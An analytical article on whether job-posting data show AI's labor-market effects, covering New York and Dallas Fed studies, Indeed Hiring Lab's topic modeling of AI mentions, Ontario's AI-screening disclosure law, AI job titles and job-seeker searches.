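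In May 2026, Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa published the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026). They compared occupations scoring at least 0.2 out of 1 with all others, before and after ChatGPT's release. In outline, the model is

ln Vₒₜ = αₒ + γₜ + βₜHₒ + εₒₜ

V is the number of postings for occupation o in quarter t. α accounts for the occupation's usual number of postings, γ accounts for economy-wide swings, and ε is the unexplained remainder. H is 1 for a high-exposure occupation and 0 for any other. The result of interest is β, the gap between the two groups relative to the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

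The gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear additional break after ChatGPT's release, and stabilized after 2023. If AI had caused the gap, β should have stayed near zero until late 2022 and then fallen. Postings for junior and senior roles within exposed occupations also moved roughly in parallel. The New York Fed researchers concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but isn't the main cause.

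In September 2026, Dallas Fed economists Dodini and Smith reached a more worrying conclusion in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same industry in Texas, so that a slump across the tech industry wouldn't look like an effect of AI. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, postings were 5% lower by the end of 2023 and about 8% lower by early 2025, relative to the period before ChatGPT. The same model gave similar results for the whole US, so the focus on Texas doesn't explain the disagreement with New York.

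Dodini and Smith also followed firms that posted jobs throughout the period. The more exposed firms cut their postings by similar amounts and shifted the remaining ones toward less automatable work. New companies with small staffs are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The weak point of the Dallas study is that Dodini and Smith don't discuss whether the gap was already opening before ChatGPT, as it was in the New York results. If it was, some of the 8% is due to whatever started the gap.

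The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the Dallas study found a modest total effect. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced Texas postings by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. The additional loss in 2025 was therefore less than one percentage point, while US postings on Indeed fell by 5.2% that year. A March 2026 note from the Federal Reserve in Washington also found that AI wasn't driving the slowdown in postings at the level of firms or industries, but it didn't rule out effects on particular occupations.

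This doesn't contradict the growth in AI postings. Suppose a company that used to advertise for two software developers now advertises for one "AI engineer". The AI Tracker would go up because one more posting mentions AI, while the Fed studies would show a loss because an exposed occupation has one fewer posting. If the company had kept both jobs and added "AI" to the descriptions, the Tracker would still go up, but the Fed results wouldn't change.

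The Fed studies also end too early to confirm or rule out a recent reversal in the relationship. The New York data end in 2025 and the Dallas results for occupations end in early 2025, while Gallacher finds the reversal between May 2025 and May 2026. Timing probably also explains why the New York researchers found no split between junior and senior jobs, because in Indeed Hiring Lab's data, postings at different levels moved together until early 2026, when senior postings jumped.

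## What a mention of AI says about the job

Indeed Hiring Lab estimates that about half of the US postings that mentioned AI in the year to June 2025 were mainly about building or using AI models. Many of the rest either mentioned AI because the employer used it in recruiting or didn't make clear what AI had to do with the job. In Ontario, where a new law requires employers to disclose AI screening, these disclosures probably make up most AI mentions.

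### The words around the keyword

In October 2025, Hiring Lab economist Cory Stahle published a study of the contexts in which employers mention AI, HR Dive reported. Hiring Lab searched several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 keywords and extracted the words around each match. The keywords included established terms such as "deep learning" and newer ones such as "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI model).

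Most employers used general terms. Nearly 74% of the postings contained "AI", and only 2% named ChatGPT. This supports the suspicion that the GenAI share misses many employers who have generative AI in mind.

Hiring Lab then grouped the extracts using BERTopic, a topic-modeling library that sorts texts into themes without needing them specified in advance. Grootendorst (2022) explains in *BERTopic* that the software uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It shortens the lists to make them easier to compare, then looks for dense groups of similar texts. Each group becomes a theme, and the software labels texts that don't fit any group as outliers.

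To find out what a theme is about, BERTopic scores each word in it:

score = n × log(1 + A/f)

Here n is how often the word appears in the theme, f is how often it appears in all themes together, and A is the average number of words in a theme. Suppose A is 10,000, and "load" and "experience" each appear 200 times in one theme. If "load" appears 250 times overall and "experience" 20,000 times, "load" scores about nine times as high, which suggests the theme is about freight.

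Hiring Lab found 27 themes this way and used a small language model to label them. (It calls the model Gemini 3, but an open model with 4 billion parameters is almost certainly Gemma 3, from Google's open family.) It then merged the themes into five categories and put each posting in the one it matched best, which left about a quarter without a clear theme:

| Category | Share of postings that mention AI | Implied share of all US postings (own calculation) |
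|---|---|---|
| Core AI development and use | 52.1% | 1.0–1.6% |
| No clear theme | about 25% | 0.5–0.8% |
| AI recruiting tools | 13.6% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Systems design, and AI-powered services and tools | about 8% together (calculated) | about 0.2% |
| Transportation load matching | 1% | 0.02–0.03% |

The last column is based on the assumption that 2% to 3% of all US postings mentioned AI in this period, in line with the AI Tracker. That means roughly one posting in 100 to one in 60 was mainly about building or using AI. Applying the same 52% to the June 2026 share of 5.9% would give about 3%, but the mix of mentions may have changed since the study.

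The mix also varied greatly by occupation. In food preparation and service, 95% of AI mentions were about recruiting tools. Some restaurants directed candidates to an AI hiring platform or text-messaging service. Recruiting accounted for around 70% of the AI postings for nurses and medical technicians.

In driving jobs, 47% of AI postings described using AI to match trucks with loads. More than 40% of AI postings in insurance and human resources were about AI-powered services and tools, a category of mainly customer chatbots. The core category made up more than 60% of AI postings in arts and entertainment, marketing, and management, where people are more likely to write prompts than to build models. The surge in generative AI consultants probably contributed to the figure for management.

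### How reliable the categories are

The core category behind the 52% combines building AI with using it, so the figure doesn't measure demand for AI builders alone. The category also includes themes that the model labeled cloud services, data services and business solutions. Hiring Lab's chart of the 27 themes doesn't show how many postings each contains, so readers can't separate the builders from the users. Grouping the themes differently could also have changed the 52% substantially.

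Merging also distorted the recruiting category. Healthcare postings share a lot of wording, and Hiring Lab acknowledges that some mentions of patient care and healthcare innovation ended up under recruiting. The 70% figure for nurses and medical technicians is therefore probably too high.

The rule of one category per posting has the opposite effect. A data scientist posting that describes machine learning work and ends with a notice about AI screening most likely counts only as core AI. The overall figure of 13.6% could be too high or too low.

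The 25% without a clear theme is the hardest figure to interpret. Hiring Lab thinks it likely reflects shallow mentions, and Axios went further, reporting that about a quarter of the jobs mention AI "in a performative way". But some of these postings may lack a theme only because they are unusual. If a vineyard wants someone to spot vine disease with an image-recognition system, the use is clear, but there may be too few similar postings to form a theme.

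The clustering method can produce a large leftover group by itself. de Groot, Aliannejadi and Haas (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of BERTopic on Multi-Domain Short Text*, found that BERTopic's usual method, HDBSCAN, classed most of their documents as outliers. When they replaced it with k-means, which assigns every text to a group, the themes were about as good and there were no outliers. Hiring Lab doesn't specify its clustering settings, but its 25% leftover share might have been zero with k-means.

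Some postings with shallow mentions of AI still ask for skills. Hiring Lab's examples of such mentions include "familiarity with AI", which is vague but still something the employer wants from a candidate.

Some keyword matches have nothing to do with AI. In *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026) searched about 32 million US postings for 590 AI keywords. Their main example of a false match is "torch", which is both a machine learning library and a welder's tool. To reduce the noise, they kept only sentences from postings with at least three matches, which cut the number of sentences from 5.58 million to 251,000. Many of the discarded sentences were surely about AI. Requiring three matches would produce a far lower AI share than Hiring Lab's rule, which requires one.

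### Ontario's disclosure law

Ontario is the clearest case of AI mentions rising without a matching rise in demand for AI skills. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Bill 149, Working for Workers Four Act, 2024* (2024) amended the province's employment law to require employers who use AI "to screen, assess or select applicants" to disclose this in any publicly advertised posting for the job.

The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 476/24* (2024) exempts employers with fewer than 25 employees and postings for work outside the province. It defines AI broadly, to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions.

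According to the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*, employers need only state that they use AI for screening and don't have to describe the system. They must include this statement even if an outside recruiter does the screening. A corporation can be fined up to $100,000 for a first conviction, so an employer unsure whether its software counts as AI has good reason to include the statement anyway.

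Wilson reported that the notice must also appear in application forms, but this seems to be a mistake. The act's ban on requiring Canadian experience covers application forms, while the section on AI refers only to the posting.

Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings that mention AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The share rose in all 48 occupations, by a median of 18 percentage points, and by at least 10 points in 40 of them. Pharmacy, retail, and personal care and home health had some of the largest increases. In tech, where AI mentions were already common, the share rose by about the average.

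There was little change in beauty and wellness or in dental and veterinary services. Hiring Lab's economists suggest this is partly because many salons and dental offices are small enough to be exempt.

Hiring Lab attributes the jump to the law and says the Ontario series now "primarily" measures employers' use of AI in recruitment. A rough calculation supports this. In the other nine advanced economies in the comparison, the share rose by no more than 4 points over the same months. If Ontario's share had risen by no more than that without the law, it would have reached 13% at most. The law would then account for at least 15 points of Ontario's 28% share, or more than half of the Ontario postings that mention AI.

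The effect spread beyond Ontario, although the law doesn't apply to jobs elsewhere. In the rest of Canada the share rose from 4% to 12%, and Hiring Lab found that large retailers had put the notice in their postings in other provinces too. Poleg's chart summary, which describes Canada as leading other countries in "AI-related roles", is therefore misleading. In a note on the same chart, Poleg writes more accurately that the data capture wording, not AI employment.

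The same law's pay disclosure requirement had much less effect outside Ontario. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings with pay information rose from 49% just before the law took effect to 71% in June 2026, while the share elsewhere rose only marginally. One likely reason is that a company can paste the same AI notice into every posting in the country, but has to work out a pay range for each job and may prefer to keep it private.

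Ontario also gives some idea of how many employers elsewhere use AI in hiring without mentioning it. In the US, about 0.3–0.4% of postings were mainly about AI recruiting tools in the year to June 2025. Ontario's law added notices to at least 15% of postings, on the estimate above. This probably understates AI use in hiring, since small employers are exempt and some others don't comply. If a large US state adopted a similar rule, the US share could jump without any change in the skills employers want.

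### AI in job titles

Counting job titles avoids most of the problem with screening notices, because those go at the bottom of a posting rather than in the title. Indeed Hiring Lab's July 2026 count of AI-touched titles groups similar titles under a standard label, so "Applied AI Engineer" and "AI Engineer – Urgently Needed" both count as "AI Engineer".

AI-touched job titles rose from 264 in early 2022 to 822 in early 2026, or from 2.6% to 8.3% of all US titles. These figures imply a total of roughly 10,000 titles in both years, so the increase doesn't come from Indeed having more titles to count.

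All five European countries in the study also had sharp increases, from a lower base:

| Country | AI-touched titles, early 2026 | Share of all titles | Share of AI-touched titles outside tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 822 | 8.3% | 63% |
| Germany | 288 | 4.2% | 59% |
| UK | 160 | 2.7% | 54% |
| France | 138 | 3.3% | 54% |
| Netherlands | 84 | 2.2% | 58% |
| Spain | 81 | 2.3% | 36% |

Hiring Lab left Italy out because the Italian word "ai" appears in many job titles that have nothing to do with artificial intelligence. For the other countries, it searched for both the English AI terms and their local versions.

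Part of the gap between countries comes from the minimum of five postings per label, which is easier to reach in a large market.

The Jerusalem Post's *63% of roles requiring AI understanding are not in tech at all* mistakenly presents the figure as a share of jobs. It is a share of labels, and each tech label may well have far more postings than a non-tech one.

A mention of AI in a job title is stronger evidence that the job requires AI skill than a keyword in the description, because the employer has chosen to make AI prominent, but it doesn't prove it. The real estate agent's "AI Lead System", for example, is a tool that comes with the job, and Hiring Lab acknowledges that some employers may put AI in a title to look innovative.

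### From building AI to using it

Hiring Lab identified three clusters among the new AI-touched titles. The first is enablement and consulting, where account managers, operations managers and others advise on AI or manage its adoption. The second is AI training and content creation, which includes language specialists and voice-recording contractors who produce or review training data for AI models, as well as designers and marketers who make content with AI. The third is instruction, where coaches, lecturers and corporate trainers teach people to use AI tools.

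Few jobs whose postings mention AI involve building models. One employer in Germany wanted an HR manager who could use AI to increase efficiency, and employers in France wanted salespeople to sell AI products. These examples fit Indeed Hiring Lab's view that generative AI skills have driven the growth in AI mentions since 2023.

Data from the job site SEEK suggest that employers are also becoming more specific. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* (2026) reported that mentions of Claude in SEEK's job ads rose 274% in one quarter and those of Gemini rose 156%. Mentions of agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, nearly tripled in a year.

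These growth rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many ads they are based on, since a rare term can triple and still be rare. Mentions of "responsible AI", for example, grew from almost none in 2019 to 0.9% of AI-related postings in 2025, on average across 22 countries, according to Onrec's *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise*.

The evidence suggests a shift toward using, teaching and introducing AI, but nobody has measured it directly. Stahle's study covers a single year and combines building AI with using it. The study of job titles compares several years, but Hiring Lab doesn't give the sizes of the three clusters. Hiring Lab also searched titles only for the terms "AI", "GenAI", "AGI" and "artificial intelligence", so the count rises when an employer renames a machine learning engineer job "AI engineer", even if the work hasn't changed.

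The spread of AI mentions outside tech is weak evidence too, because many of the mentions in restaurant and hospital postings are about recruiting. A better test would run the same topic model on postings from 2021 and 2025, with separate categories for building AI and using it.

Jobs that use AI have probably been added to jobs that build it. HR Dive cited a 2025 Indeed analysis in which demand for AI and machine learning engineers had risen 334% since the start of 2020. "Shift" may also be the wrong word if it suggests that employers want fewer people to build AI.

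### Job seekers' searches

Indeed Hiring Lab found that job seekers' searches for AI roles also grew elevenfold between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early 2026, while total search activity stayed about the same. Searches for AI roles roughly tripled in the first few months, then leveled off until mid-2024. They rose again that year, dipped, and accelerated sharply in early 2025.

Searches for AI terms were still less than 1% of all searches in early 2026, when nearly 5% of US postings mentioned AI. Hiring Lab counted searches for only five phrases, such as "ai" and "generative ai", but counted postings using the Tracker's full keyword list. When it used the full list for both, it still found far fewer searches than postings. It concluded that demand for AI skills "is outpacing the number of people directly searching for them".

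Many postings that mention AI don't ask for AI skills, so the gap between postings and searches is smaller than it looks. In February 2026, 4.9% of postings mentioned AI. If the proportions from Stahle's study still held, 52% of those were mainly about building or using it, which would be about 2.5% of all postings. That is still more than twice the share of searches.

Comparing the share of postings that mention AI with the share of searches that do is questionable, because postings are much longer. Those that Meisenbacher and Norlander studied averaged 875 words, while a job search usually has only a few. An accountant who is happy to work with AI will probably search for "accountant", and may then apply for a job whose description mentions AI. A low share of searches therefore doesn't mean that few people want these jobs.

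Job seekers have been catching up, so "outpacing" is also wrong as a description of growth. The US share of postings that mention AI was between 1.6% and 3.3% when ChatGPT came out, so it had grown threefold at most by February 2026, while searches grew elevenfold.

Applications would be a better measure of interest than searches. In Ontario, Hiring Lab found that postings outside tech received similar numbers of applications per day whether or not they mentioned AI. But most of those mentions are probably notices that the employer uses AI to screen applicants, so the result is weak evidence of how many people want jobs that require AI skills.
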